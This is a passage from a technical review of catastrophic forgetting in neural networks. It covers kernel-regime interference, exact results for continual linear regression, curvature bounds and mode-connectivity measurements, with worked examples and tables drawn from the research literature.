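The last column gives the length of the shortest step that corrects B's output while leaving A's unchanged. At 90 degrees, this joint solution is only about 1 percent further away than the point where ordinary training on B stops, but that training does not reach it. More generally, Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite on a sphere of inputs if the activation function is not a polynomial. Two tasks with distinct inputs on that sphere therefore have a joint solution whatever their labels, at a distance that does not grow with width. As a lazy network gets wider, the relative distances from its solution for A to a solution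 for B and to a joint solution both tend to zero, while the forgetting caused by training on B alone tends to a constant.

That constant is sometimes zero. Inputs that point in opposite directions do not interfere in the ReLU network, because a hidden unit that is active for one is inactive for the other. Perpendicular inputs interfere a little, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so overlap on average. With tanh units, which take both signs, the contributions for perpendicular inputs cancel, and the limit of K_AB is zero. A finite network still has some random interference, since its kernel differs from the limit by order 1/√width. Widening the network removes this random interference but not the interference present in the limiting kernel.

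*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) uses the same expression, with an extra term for weight decay, to separate the causes of forgetting. These include the overlap between the weight directions that matter for A and those that matter for B, and the size of the old network's errors on B. If the old network already fits B, training on B does not change it, so there is no forgetting, however great the overlap. Similar tasks tend to have a large overlap but small errors, so the formula does not imply that the most similar tasks interfere most. However, *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Karakida and Akaho, 2021) finds forgetting in the lazy regime even when the functions to be learned are very similar.

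Since the interference runs along the rows of J_A, a learner that stores those rows can remove their directions from every update on B. In the linear model, this leads to the nearest joint solution. Doan and colleagues tested this method, orthogonal gradient descent, with limited memory on a sequence of tasks made from CIFAR-100 images, and it reduced average forgetting from 22.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Penalising distance from the old weights is less useful. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026) prove in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* that such a penalty has the same effect as a smaller step size in their linearised setting.

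Taheri and colleagues also bound forgetting in a network with one hidden layer of m units, trained on a sequence of classification tasks. In each task, each class consists of two clusters of points on opposite sides of the origin, and the cluster centres of different tasks are perpendicular. Their upper limit on the rise in an earlier task's training loss has three terms, and only one, proportional to 1/√m, falls with width. An upper limit that stays above zero does not prove that forgetting persists in wide networks, but their expression for the change in loss on general data also has a leading term that does not depend on width. In their experiments, increasing the width from 1,000 to 10,000 hidden units had almost no effect on forgetting. Larger training sets for the later tasks reduced forgetting of the first, because noise in the updates averaged out.

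### Networks that learn features

In a network that learns features, the kernel changes during training. Training on A changes the hidden representations, and with them K_BB and K_AB, and training on B changes them again. The formula K_AB K_BB⁻¹ e_B therefore no longer gives the total change in A's outputs. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) shows that only an instantaneous version holds, in which A's outputs change at the rate K_AB e_B at each moment of training on B, with K_AB and e_B at their current values. Forgetting accumulates from these changes, so it depends on the whole training path. The features learned from A could reduce forgetting by making the initial errors on B smaller, or increase it by making the two tasks' gradients overlap more.

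The estimate of relative distance also depends on how the outputs are scaled. Some theories of feature learning divide the outputs by a further √m, which makes every sensitivity √m times smaller and the estimated step √m times longer. In a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the weight vector has length about √(m(d+1)), so the estimated relative distance is √(n/(d+1)). For 100 examples and 399 inputs, that is 50 percent at any width. The linear approximation is unreliable for such a long step, so the figure indicates only that the weights must move substantially. With several hidden layers, the square weight matrices between them make the weight vector much longer, and by the same estimate the relative distance falls roughly as √(n/m). A network can therefore change its features considerably while its weights move a small fraction of their length.

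The assumption that σ_min stays well above zero is also doubtful for practical networks. When Chizat and colleagues forced widened image classifiers into the lazy regime, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57 to 62 percent, against 90 to 91 percent with ordinary training. Training accuracy was just as low, even though the linearised models had more weights than equations. The cause was poor conditioning, with some singular values so small that gradient descent made almost no progress in the corresponding directions. Such a model may have a solution, but the distance bound is very loose, and training may stop long before reaching the solution.

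Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested a related requirement, that the Jacobian should change by at most σ_min/6 within a distance of 3‖e‖/σ_min from the start. The requirement failed at every width they tried, up to ten million hidden units on a problem with 16 examples. It is a sufficient but not necessary condition from a convergence theorem for a particular optimiser, so the theorem does not apply to those networks, but they may still have a nearby solution.

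Near any setting of the weights, the linear approximation is accurate for short enough steps, whether or not earlier training was lazy. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues is proportional to the size of the error, so it can be small at w_A just because the network already performs well on B. The step and the change in A's outputs are then also small, provided the relevant singular values are not tiny. For a network that has learned features, the argument for a nearby solution therefore depends less on the number of weights than on how much of B the network can already do.

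## Two regression tasks that can be solved exactly

Researchers usually have to train a deep network to find out how well it still performs task A after training on task B. For linear regression, they can calculate this. The same calculation applies to a network in the lazy regime, with the gradients of its outputs with respect to its weights in place of the inputs. It gives separate values for the distance to the nearest solution of B, the distance to the nearest joint solution, and how much training on B worsens performance on A.

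### Training as a series of projections

By the nearest-point rule described earlier, gradient descent on a linear regression task stops at the point in the task's solution set closest to where it started. This move is called an orthogonal projection because it is perpendicular to the set. Evron and colleagues therefore treated training on a sequence of tasks as a series of projections, each onto the current task's solution set.

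Suppose that a joint solution w\* exists. It lies in B's solution set, so the old weights, the new weights and w\* form a triangle with a right angle at the new weights. By Pythagoras' theorem,

(distance to w\* before)² = (length of the step)² + (distance to w\* after)²

Training on B therefore never moves the weights further from any solution to both tasks. It can still raise the error on A, because the weights leave A's solution set.

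### One example per task

Let each task have a single example with label 1 and an input of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. Training starts with all weights at zero. Fitting A makes the weights equal to A's input, so the output on B's example is c and the error there is 1 − c. The shortest correction adds 1 − c times B's input, a step of length 1 − c. That step changes A's output by c(1 − c), as the kernel formula from the previous section also gives, so the squared error on A rises from zero to

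c²(1 − c)²

Reaching the nearest joint solution requires a step that corrects the output on B without changing the output on A. Only the part of B's input that is perpendicular to A's input can contribute, and this part has length √(1 − c²). The step must therefore have length (1 − c)/√(1 − c²) = √((1 − c)/(1 + c)).

| Cosine c | A's output after training on B | Squared error on A | Distance to nearest B solution | Distance to nearest joint solution |
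|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| −0.9 | −0.71 | 2.92 | 1.90 | 4.36 |

There is no forgetting at c = 1, where the tasks are identical and B needs no correction, or at c = 0, where the correction has no effect on A. In between, the error on A peaks at 1/16 when c = ½. At this value, measured from where training on B starts, the nearest joint solution is only 15 percent further away than the nearest solution to B, yet training ends 0.29 away from the joint solution.

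At c = −0.9 the inputs are nearly opposite but have the same label, so the tasks almost contradict each other. The nearest joint solution is more than twice as far away as the nearest solution to B, and its distance grows without bound as c approaches −1. After training on B, the squared error on A is 2.92, compared with 1 for a model with all weights at zero.

In the previous section's ReLU table, forgetting grew steadily as the inputs moved closer together because the error on B was held at 1. Here the labels agree, so learning A also reduces the model's error on B. As in the previous section's random-feature model, the number of weights makes no difference if the angle stays the same.

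The angle at which forgetting peaks depends on the labels. Evron and colleagues fixed the length of the shortest joint solution at 1 and looked for the labels that cause the most forgetting. For an angle θ between the inputs, the worst squared error on A is cos²θ sin²θ, which peaks at ¼ when θ is 45 degrees. With several examples per task, a set of principal angles describes how the space spanned by A's inputs lies relative to the space spanned by B's. They proved that A is not forgotten for any choice of labels only if each of these angles is 0 or 90 degrees.

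Repetition changes which tasks are hardest. If training alternates between A and B, the worst squared error on A after n rounds is the maximum of (cos²θ)^(2n−1) sin²θ over all angles θ. After ten rounds the worst angle has fallen from 45 degrees to about 13, because nearly parallel tasks interfere little at first but the interference shrinks very slowly. At an angle of 1 degree, the weights can still be at 97 percent of their original distance from the shortest joint solution after 100 rounds. The squared error on A is only about 0.0003, as it was after the first round. With a tolerance of 0.001, these weights count as a joint solution, although the nearest exact one may be far away.

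### Rotated copies of a task

Extra weights reduce forgetting if they change the angles between the tasks. Goldfarb and Hand (2023) studied a case where they do in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*. In their model, a few hidden features determine each label, and the inputs are p noisy mixtures of those features. Task B has the same n labels as task A, and its inputs are task A's inputs after a random rotation of the whole p-dimensional space. The rotation stands in for the pixel shuffling that creates new tasks in permuted MNIST, a common benchmark built from images of handwritten digits.

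They bounded how much training on B raises the expected squared error on new examples from A. When p is at least 17n, the rise is with high probability at most about 66√(n/p) times the error of a model that always outputs zero, plus a term that is small unless the features are very noisy. Because the constant is so large, the bound is below the zero model's error only when there are more than 4,356 weights per example. In their simulations, with 100 examples and 20 hidden features, forgetting already fell steadily as p grew to 2,000, so the benefit appears at much smaller p than the theorem guarantees.

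Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With p weights, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√p, or 0.01 for 10,000 weights. In the one-example case, c = 0.01 gives a squared error on task A of about 0.0001.

This does not bring a solution to B any closer. At c = 0 the nearest one is at a distance of 1, the full length of the weight vector that training on A produced. The same holds in the model of Goldfarb and Hand, where B's shortest solution is a rotated copy of A's, with the same length and an almost perpendicular direction. Training on B does little harm to A in their model because the long step to B's solution is in a direction that hardly affects A's outputs. Goldfarb and Hand nevertheless repeat the 2016 claim that over-parameterisation probably puts a solution to B near the solutions to A.

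Their result is compatible with the theorems on lazy networks, in which forgetting tends to a constant as the network widens, because adding weights has a different effect in each setting. In linear regression each weight belongs to one input feature, so adding weights means adding features, and a random rotation spreads the two tasks over all of them. Widening a network does not change the images, and the angle between the two tasks' gradients tends to a limit that the inputs and the architecture determine.

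A small rise in error could also mean that the model had learned little from A. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, ruled this out by bounding the error itself. If there are many more examples than hidden features and many more weights than examples, A's error is low after training on A and stays low after training on B. Adding weights cannot bring either bound to zero, because the ratio of hidden features to examples limits how low each can go. The constants are again large, including a factor of 72 on the square root of that ratio.

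### Similarity and spare weights together

The second task can also be made by rotating only part of the space. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) varies the size of that part and derives an exact formula for the resulting forgetting. Task A can have any inputs, provided that a linear model can fit the labels. Task B keeps A's labels but randomly rotates its inputs within m randomly chosen dimensions out of p. The share of dimensions rotated, α = m/p, measures how different the tasks are.

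The degree of over-parameterisation is β = 1 − r/p, where r is the number of independent equations that each task imposes. At β = 0, the interpolation threshold, a task has exactly one solution. As β approaches 1, the weights far outnumber the equations.

Goldfarb and colleagues averaged the squared error on A over the random rotations and took the worst case over all datasets, on a scale where a model with zero weights scores 1. Apart from terms of order 1/p, the result is

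α [2 + β(α³ − 6α² + 11α − 8) + β²(−5α³ + 22α² − 30α + 12) + β³(5α³ − 18α² + 20α − 6)]

At β = 0 this reduces to 2α, and as β approaches 1 it becomes α²(1 − α)². The table gives values for intermediate cases.

| Share rotated, α | 1 weight per equation | 2 weights | 10 weights | 100 weights | Limit of many weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
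| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0 |

For complete rotations, the bottom row, the formula simplifies to s + 2s² − s³, where s = r/p is the number of equations per weight. Forgetting then falls from 2 to 0.01 as the number of weights per equation rises from 1 to 100. In the row for α = 0.5, forgetting drops sharply at first but then stays near 1/16 however many weights there are. Over-parameterisation alone therefore does not prevent forgetting, even though a joint solution almost certainly exists in this model once there are at least two weights per equation, as Goldfarb and colleagues note. With exactly two, training on a completely rotated task leaves the model almost as bad at A as if it had never trained on A.

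The limit α²(1 − α)² is the one-example formula c²(1 − c)² with c = 1 − α, where c is the cosine between the input and its rotated copy. A random rotation within m of the p dimensions leaves a share 1 − α of the input's squared length in place and turns the rest in a new direction, which in a large space is almost perpendicular to the old one. The cosine is therefore about 1 − α. The same holds for a task with several examples if the weights far outnumber them, because each example then interferes almost only with its own rotated copy.

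Which tasks cause the most forgetting depends on the number of weights. With 10 weights per equation, forgetting increases up to complete rotation, while with 100 it is greatest for half-rotated tasks. Evron and colleagues had found that tasks at 45 degrees cause the most forgetting, and Goldfarb and colleagues reconcile this with their own result through the angles that random rotations produce. In two dimensions, two random lines are on average 45 degrees apart, so a completely random second task is on average at the most harmful angle. In many dimensions, they are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, which is far from that angle.

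Goldfarb and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in networks. They trained a two-layer network with 400 units per hidden layer on sequences of up to four tasks made from 28-by-28-pixel MNIST images. For each new task they shuffled a central square of pixels. Forgetting was greatest when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, covering about a third to three quarters of the image, and lower when they shuffled the whole image. Tasks made from images of handwritten letters gave the same result.

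They repeated the experiment with much narrower networks, 20 units wide for digits and 40 for letters, which could still fit the training data. The hump was less pronounced, and completely shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. These results match the shape of the formula's curve, but not the amount of forgetting it predicts. The share of pixels shuffled is only a rough counterpart of α, since the edges of a digit image are mostly blank. Shuffling pixels is also an unusually convenient way to create a new task, and both papers on random rotations acknowledge some researchers' criticism that it is a best case.

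### Many tasks in turn

With more than two tasks, small steps can add up. Take a model with two weights, where each task's solution set is a line through the joint solution (1, 0). The first line is the horizontal axis, and each later line is rotated a further 0.9 degrees, so the 101st is vertical. Training starts at (0, 0), which solves the first task.

Each new task's line of solutions passes within 0.016 of the current weights, so the next task always has a solution very close by. But the steps go around the joint solution and barely approach it, and after 100 steps the weights are still 0.99 away from it. The first task requires the second weight to be 0, but its absolute value is now 0.99. With inputs of length 1, the average loss over all the tasks is 0.24.

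Evron and colleagues built a harsher sequence of tasks, in which most of the early solution sets lie close to the first and almost perpendicular to the last. As the sequence grows, the average squared error on the earlier tasks approaches its maximum, even though one setting of the weights solves every task.

This cannot happen if the tasks come in random order. Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that expected forgetting after k randomly drawn tasks is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is now the average number of equations per task. For a model with a million weights, that bound is useless until the model has trained on millions of tasks, so the natural next step was to remove d from the bound.

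*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting one task completely is the same as taking a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a different loss, half the squared distance to the task's solution set. This leads to a bound on forgetting after k tasks that falls as 1/k^(1/4), whatever the number of weights. The paper also proves a bound of this form for random sequences in which each task appears only once, so a long random sequence avoids catastrophic forgetting without repetition.

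Attia and colleagues then improved the bound to 13/√k, as quoted in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025). In April 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) improved the rate to 1/k^(3/4). Two months later, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) reached 1/k, the best possible rate apart from the constant. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many tasks at the 1/√k rate and ten times as many at the 1/k rate.

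The right-angled triangle shows why 1/k is plausible. When a new task moves the weights by a distance s, the squared distance to w\* falls by s². Over k tasks these falls add up to at most the initial squared distance, so the average fall is at most the initial squared distance divided by k. For a one-example task with an input of length 1, s² is also the squared error on that task just before training on it. Because tasks are drawn at random, the expected error on the new task equals the average error over all tasks, so the error averaged over the whole run shrinks as 1/k.

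It is harder to show that the error at the end of the run is no worse than this average. Dereziński and Dong compared a random sequence of k + 1 tasks with the same sequence after deleting one task. The shortened sequence has the same statistics as any random sequence of k tasks, so the expected fall at the last step equals the average effect of deleting a task at a random position. The effects of all k + 1 possible deletions sum to at most three times the squared distance at the start, and dividing by k + 1 gives the rate. ChatGPT produced this proof after Google's Gemini suggested a connection to functional analysis.

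Schliserman and Koren gave a simpler proof in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (October 2026) and turned the result into a bound on forgetting itself. If training starts at zero and the largest singular value of every task's data is at most 1, the expected average loss on the tasks seen is at most 10‖w\*‖²/k. For 100 random draws from the rotating lines, the bound is 0.1, compared with 0.24 when the lines come in sequence. They proved the same rate for linear classification, up to an extra factor of log²k.

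The factor ‖w\*‖² can grow as tasks accumulate, because a longer weight vector may be needed to solve them all. If 100 tasks each have one example with label 1, and all the inputs are perpendicular and of length 1, the shortest joint solution has a squared length of 100. The bound after 100 tasks is then 10, although the true forgetting is zero and even an untrained model has an average loss of only 0.5. The bound is therefore informative only when one fairly short weight vector solves all the tasks.

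Random order is also safer than some orders that look more sensible. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* examines rules that use the current weights to pick each next task greedily. In a single pass, such a rule can cause catastrophic forgetting even in a model with only three weights, however long the task sequence. Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle brings forgetting down to zero, but in the worst case the number of steps needed grows with the square of the number of tasks.

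### Networks whose solution sets are curved

Linear regression leaves out much of what happens in a real network. Its features are fixed, so training on A cannot build a representation that makes B easier. These results also assume that training on each task continues to a perfect fit, while engineers often stop earlier. Most also assume that one setting of the weights solves every task, which rules out tasks that contradict each other.

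Some researchers have done exact calculations for networks whose features are not fixed, often with methods from statistical physics. Sebastian Lee, Sebastian Goldt and Andrew Saxe analysed a two-layer network that learns from two "teacher" networks in turn, with a separate output layer for each task. Evron and colleagues report that forgetting in this analysis is also greatest at intermediate similarity, although the similarity is between the teachers and not the inputs. Schliserman and colleagues point out that such methods typically apply only to shallow networks or in the limit of infinite width.

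Their own approach keeps the projection picture for deep networks in which scaling all the weights scales the output. The earlier account of their work mentioned a model with four weights that forgets catastrophically on two tasks. Its output is

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

Apart from small offsets needed for the proof, task A has the input (1/9, 1) and task B has the input (1/9, −1). Both have the label +1, and an output of at least 1 counts as a solution. Setting u₁ = 3 and the other weights to zero solves both tasks.

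When the weights start at zero, the nearest solution to A sets u₂ = 1, which gives an output of −1 on B. The nearest solution to B then lowers u₂ to 0.5 and raises v₂ to 1.12, which brings A's output down to −1. Further rounds only move u₂ and v₂ back and forth. The output depends on the square of u₁, so a small change in u₁ near zero has almost no effect, and u₁ never moves. The weights stay at least 2 away from every joint solution.

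A linear model with the same two inputs behaves differently. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of the current input, so it also raises the first weight a little, and repeated training eventually reaches the joint solution. This takes many rounds because the inputs have a cosine of about −0.98.

Schliserman and colleagues show that the failure persists when the inputs change slightly, whatever the order of the tasks, so it does not depend on an unusual dataset. But they also prove that a network with smooth activations converges exponentially fast to a joint solution if it starts close enough to one and the tasks come in random or cyclic order. They suggest that this may describe large pretrained models, which often have a small loss on a new task before any further training.

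The theorem requires the starting point to lie within a certain radius, which shrinks as the network's output curves more sharply with the weights. For a large network this radius is probably tiny, so the guarantee may not cover real fine-tuning even if the conclusion holds there. The guaranteed convergence speed also tends to fall with depth, because it depends on the output's sensitivity to the weights, which typically grows exponentially with the number of layers. Deeper networks may still converge faster in practice.

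## Measurements of the loss around and between trained networks

The theorems and solvable models cover networks that are linear, very wide or very small. For ordinary networks, researchers have to measure the loss. They cannot map all of it, because even a grid with two points along each axis would take 2^1,000,000 evaluations for a network with a million weights. Instead, they measure its curvature at a trained solution or evaluate it along selected lines, planes and curves. Each method can miss features that are visible with another.

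### Curvature at a solution

The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. At a solution where the gradient is zero, moving a distance s along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λs².

For a network with a million weights, H has 10¹² entries, too many to write out. But a program can multiply H by a vector without storing H, and repeated multiplication turns almost any starting vector towards the direction in which the loss curves most steeply. This method finds the largest few eigenvalues but gives no detail about the many small ones, and it describes the loss only close to the solution.

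Cooper's theorem gives the number of curved directions at a solution, which equals the number of equations, but not how steep they are. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (Feng and Tu, 2020) measured the steepness for a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on MNIST. Feng and Tu recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers over ten passes through the data, late in training, and ranked directions by how much the weights varied along them. Leaving out one direction of steady drift, the first 35 directions held more than 90 percent of the variance. When they moved the weights along each ranked direction, the loss rose faster in the directions where the weights had varied more. Random noise in training therefore moved the weights most in the steepest directions, whereas one would expect a ball jostled about in a valley to move most in the flattest ones.

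Steep directions are so rare that a random direction almost always looks flat. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) took pairs of trained ResNet-20 image classifiers at 16 times the standard width. They moved one network in a random direction by the distance to its partner, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed. When they moved it five times as far, its accuracy held for a short stretch and then dropped sharply.

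The flat stretch appears because the curvature along a random direction is usually close to the average over all directions. Suppose a network has a million weights, with curvature 10 in 100 directions and no curvature in the rest, so that the average curvature is 0.001. A random move of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0005, while a move of the same length along a steep direction raises it by 5. A random slice can therefore greatly understate how much gradient updates would raise the loss.

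### The curvature bound on forgetting

The approximation for forgetting that appeared earlier, in the discussion of distance, comes from a short derivation. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), begin with task A's loss near its solution w_A. If training on task B moves the weights by Δw, then

L_A(w_A + Δw) ≈ L_A(w_A) + Δwᵀ∇L_A(w_A) + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

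Training on A ended where the gradient is close to zero, so the middle term drops out. Let cᵢ be the component of Δw along the eigenvector with curvature λᵢ. Then

forgetting ≈ ½ (λ₁c₁² + … + λ_p c_p²) ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δw‖²

because replacing every curvature with the largest one can only increase the sum. In the three-weight model, where the largest curvature is 1, the limit is 0.18 for the move that training on B made and 0.28 for the longer move to the nearest joint solution. The actual rises were 0.065 and zero.

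Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that in a high-dimensional space the move resembles a random vector, so the bound would be loose and the sum of all the curvatures would be a better guide. But training on B follows B's gradients. Where these overlap with A's gradients, as measured by the cross-task kernel, more of the move falls along A's steep directions than if it were random.

The formula also depends on the quadratic approximation being accurate. Feng and Tu found that the logarithm of the loss, not the loss itself, was close to quadratic along the directions they tested. If that fit extends far enough, the actual loss is 2.7 times its minimum where the quadratic formula gives twice the minimum, and 55 times where the formula gives five times. Forgetting can therefore exceed the supposed limit after a long move.

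### Less forgetting from a different training regime

The bound suggests that finding a flatter solution to A, or moving less when learning B, would reduce forgetting without adding weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to do both with ordinary training settings. Their "stable" regime used small batches of examples, a high learning rate that fell after each task, and dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training.

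The learning rate affects curvature because gradient descent is unstable where the curvature is too high. On the loss ½λw², which has curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so w grows without limit if λ is above 2/η. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) write in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that, at a constant learning rate, the largest curvature usually rises during training to about 2/η and then oscillates around that value. This threshold is 40 for a learning rate of 0.05 and 8 for 0.25.

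In a test on MNIST with shuffled pixels, forgetting of the first task was 19.4 when both tasks used the plain regime, 12.5 when only the second used the stable regime, 4.8 when only the first did, and 1.6 when both did. The first task's regime mattered more, as expected from the bound if flatness at that task's solution is important.

The researchers also trained networks of fixed size on sequences of 20 tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent over all tasks. The "best" columns show the final accuracy plus the reported forgetting, which is roughly the highest accuracy each task reached at any point.

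| Sequence | Final, plain | Final, stable | Best, plain | Best, stable | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 44.4 | 80.1 | 95 | 89 | 86.5 |
| Rotated digits | 46.3 | 70.8 | 96 | 80 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100 in groups of five classes | 40.4 | 59.9 | 70 | 68 | 64.8 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method for preventing forgetting reached 70.7, 48.5 and 42.7 percent. The plain and stable networks had the same number of weights, so the number of weights alone cannot explain how much a network forgets.

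On the digit tasks, however, networks trained under the stable regime learned the individual tasks less well, by about 6 points on shuffled digits and 15 on rotated ones. On CIFAR-100 the drop was small. A falling learning rate limits how far later tasks can move the weights, so part of the reduction in forgetting probably comes from stopping short of a good solution to task B. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured lower curvature and shorter moves in the stable networks, but they acknowledge that the same settings may reduce forgetting in other ways.

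### Curvature in language models

Most studies of curvature have used networks of around ten million weights. Each measurement can take hundreds of multiplications by the Hessian H, and the fast code that language models depend on often cannot compute second derivatives. Kalra and colleagues avoid both problems by increasing the size of the next training update until the loss goes up. If the loss first rises at a learning rate of η_c, they report 2/η_c as the curvature, which they call critical sharpness. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, this equals an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each one. The measurement takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

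Kalra and colleagues applied this to saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The curvature of the loss dropped quickly at the start of pretraining and then rose for the rest of pretraining, as it does in small networks whose learning rate falls over time. It kept rising in the next stage of training, on a curated mix of text. So a large language model does not necessarily move into ever flatter regions as it trains.

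They also measured how far an update computed from one dataset can go before the loss on another starts to rise. When the update came mostly from mathematical text, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp as the losses on the other tasks they checked. Adding pretraining text lowered this ratio. The curves for the different tasks crossed when pretraining text made up about 70 percent of the mix. In training runs of a billion tokens, about 60 percent gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge.

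This measure relies on the pretrained model not being at a minimum of its pretraining loss. At an exact minimum, any step with a component along a curved direction would immediately raise that loss, and the measured sharpness would be infinite. The gradient term that Mirzadeh and colleagues dropped therefore matters for language models. It can make the pretraining loss fall at first if the two gradients agree, or rise faster than the curvature bound allows if they conflict.

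### Curved paths between separately trained networks

Curvature describes the loss around one solution. To compare solutions, researchers train the same network twice from different random starting weights and measure the loss between the two results. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) did this in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* with VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The two solutions were 50 apart in weight space. Halfway along the straight line between them, the test error was 90 percent, the same as guessing among ten classes. On a plane through three such solutions, each one sits in its own isolated basin.

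A plane shows only two of the millions of dimensions, though, so it may miss low-loss paths. Garipov and colleagues looked for such a path by joining the two solutions with two straight segments that meet at an adjustable point. They repeatedly picked a random position on the path, computed the gradient of the loss there, and used it to move the adjustable point. Test error along the resulting path for VGG-16 was at most 7.3 percent, compared with about 7 percent at its ends. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found similar paths with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of points between two solutions, let each point move downhill at right angles to the chain, and added points where the loss was still high.

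| Network and dataset | Training loss at the solutions | Highest on the path | Test error at the solutions | Highest on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, 12 channels, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

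These figures from Draxler and colleagues are averages over pairs of solutions. The rises in loss are small compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. Whether the paths stay inside the solution set depends on the loss threshold that defines it. If the threshold is 0.05, the ResNet-56 solutions are in the set but the path between them leaves it. A better path might stay inside, since this kind of search gives only an upper limit on the barrier.

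Networks along these curves do not all compute the same function, unlike those on some of the paths created by spare hidden units, discussed earlier. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network 40 percent of the way along it, and this pair was already as accurate as the two end networks combined. The networks along the path must therefore make errors different enough for averaging to help.

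The curves do not show that the solutions are near each other. Garipov and colleagues found curves 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as the straight line between the solutions, which had length 50 for VGG-16. It is also unclear whether training alone would follow such a path, because the search kept the loss low by using its value at every point along the path. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (August 2026) extends this work to generative models, which produce data such as images, and to contrastive models, which learn to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. It still describes independently trained solutions as distant and unaligned.

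### Straight paths after re-ordering the neurons

Linear mode connectivity is stricter than connection by a curve, since the loss must stay low along the straight line between two networks. The usual measure is the barrier, the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends. Re-ordering a network's hidden units leaves its function unchanged, and Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the barrier between separately trained networks comes mostly from differences in this order. If so, re-ordering the units suitably would allow low-loss straight lines to connect most solutions that training finds.

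ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, has about 10^55,109 possible orders, too many to try them all. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced faster methods. One pairs units that respond alike to the same inputs. Another uses no data and re-orders one layer at a time to bring the two weight vectors as close together as possible, which takes seconds. After re-ordering, the barrier vanished on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-20 networks much wider than standard. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, it fell by 67 percent. The methods could not remove the barrier for networks of standard width, or early in training.

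Ainsworth and colleagues point out that a failed search does not refute the conjecture, because a suitable re-ordering might exist among those they did not try. However, they also constructed solutions that no re-ordering can connect by a low-loss straight line. Ordinary training did not produce these solutions, so the conjecture can still hold, but only for the solutions that training tends to find.

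Kiss and colleagues note that the original demonstration needed a particular kind of normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times the standard width, and that other researchers later extended it to other kinds of normalisation. In their own re-ordered networks, they still found large barriers at one and two times the standard width. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses a richer set of function-preserving changes than re-ordering. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a theorem about shrinking barriers in networks with one hidden layer, but the theorem does not show that straight lines are enough.

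Very wide networks may not need re-ordering. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of two separately trained ResNet-20 networks at 32 times the standard width. The averaged network lost only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The loss barrier was also small, at 0.087, but only after they rescaled the outputs. The effect disappeared when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and they tested it only on small image datasets.

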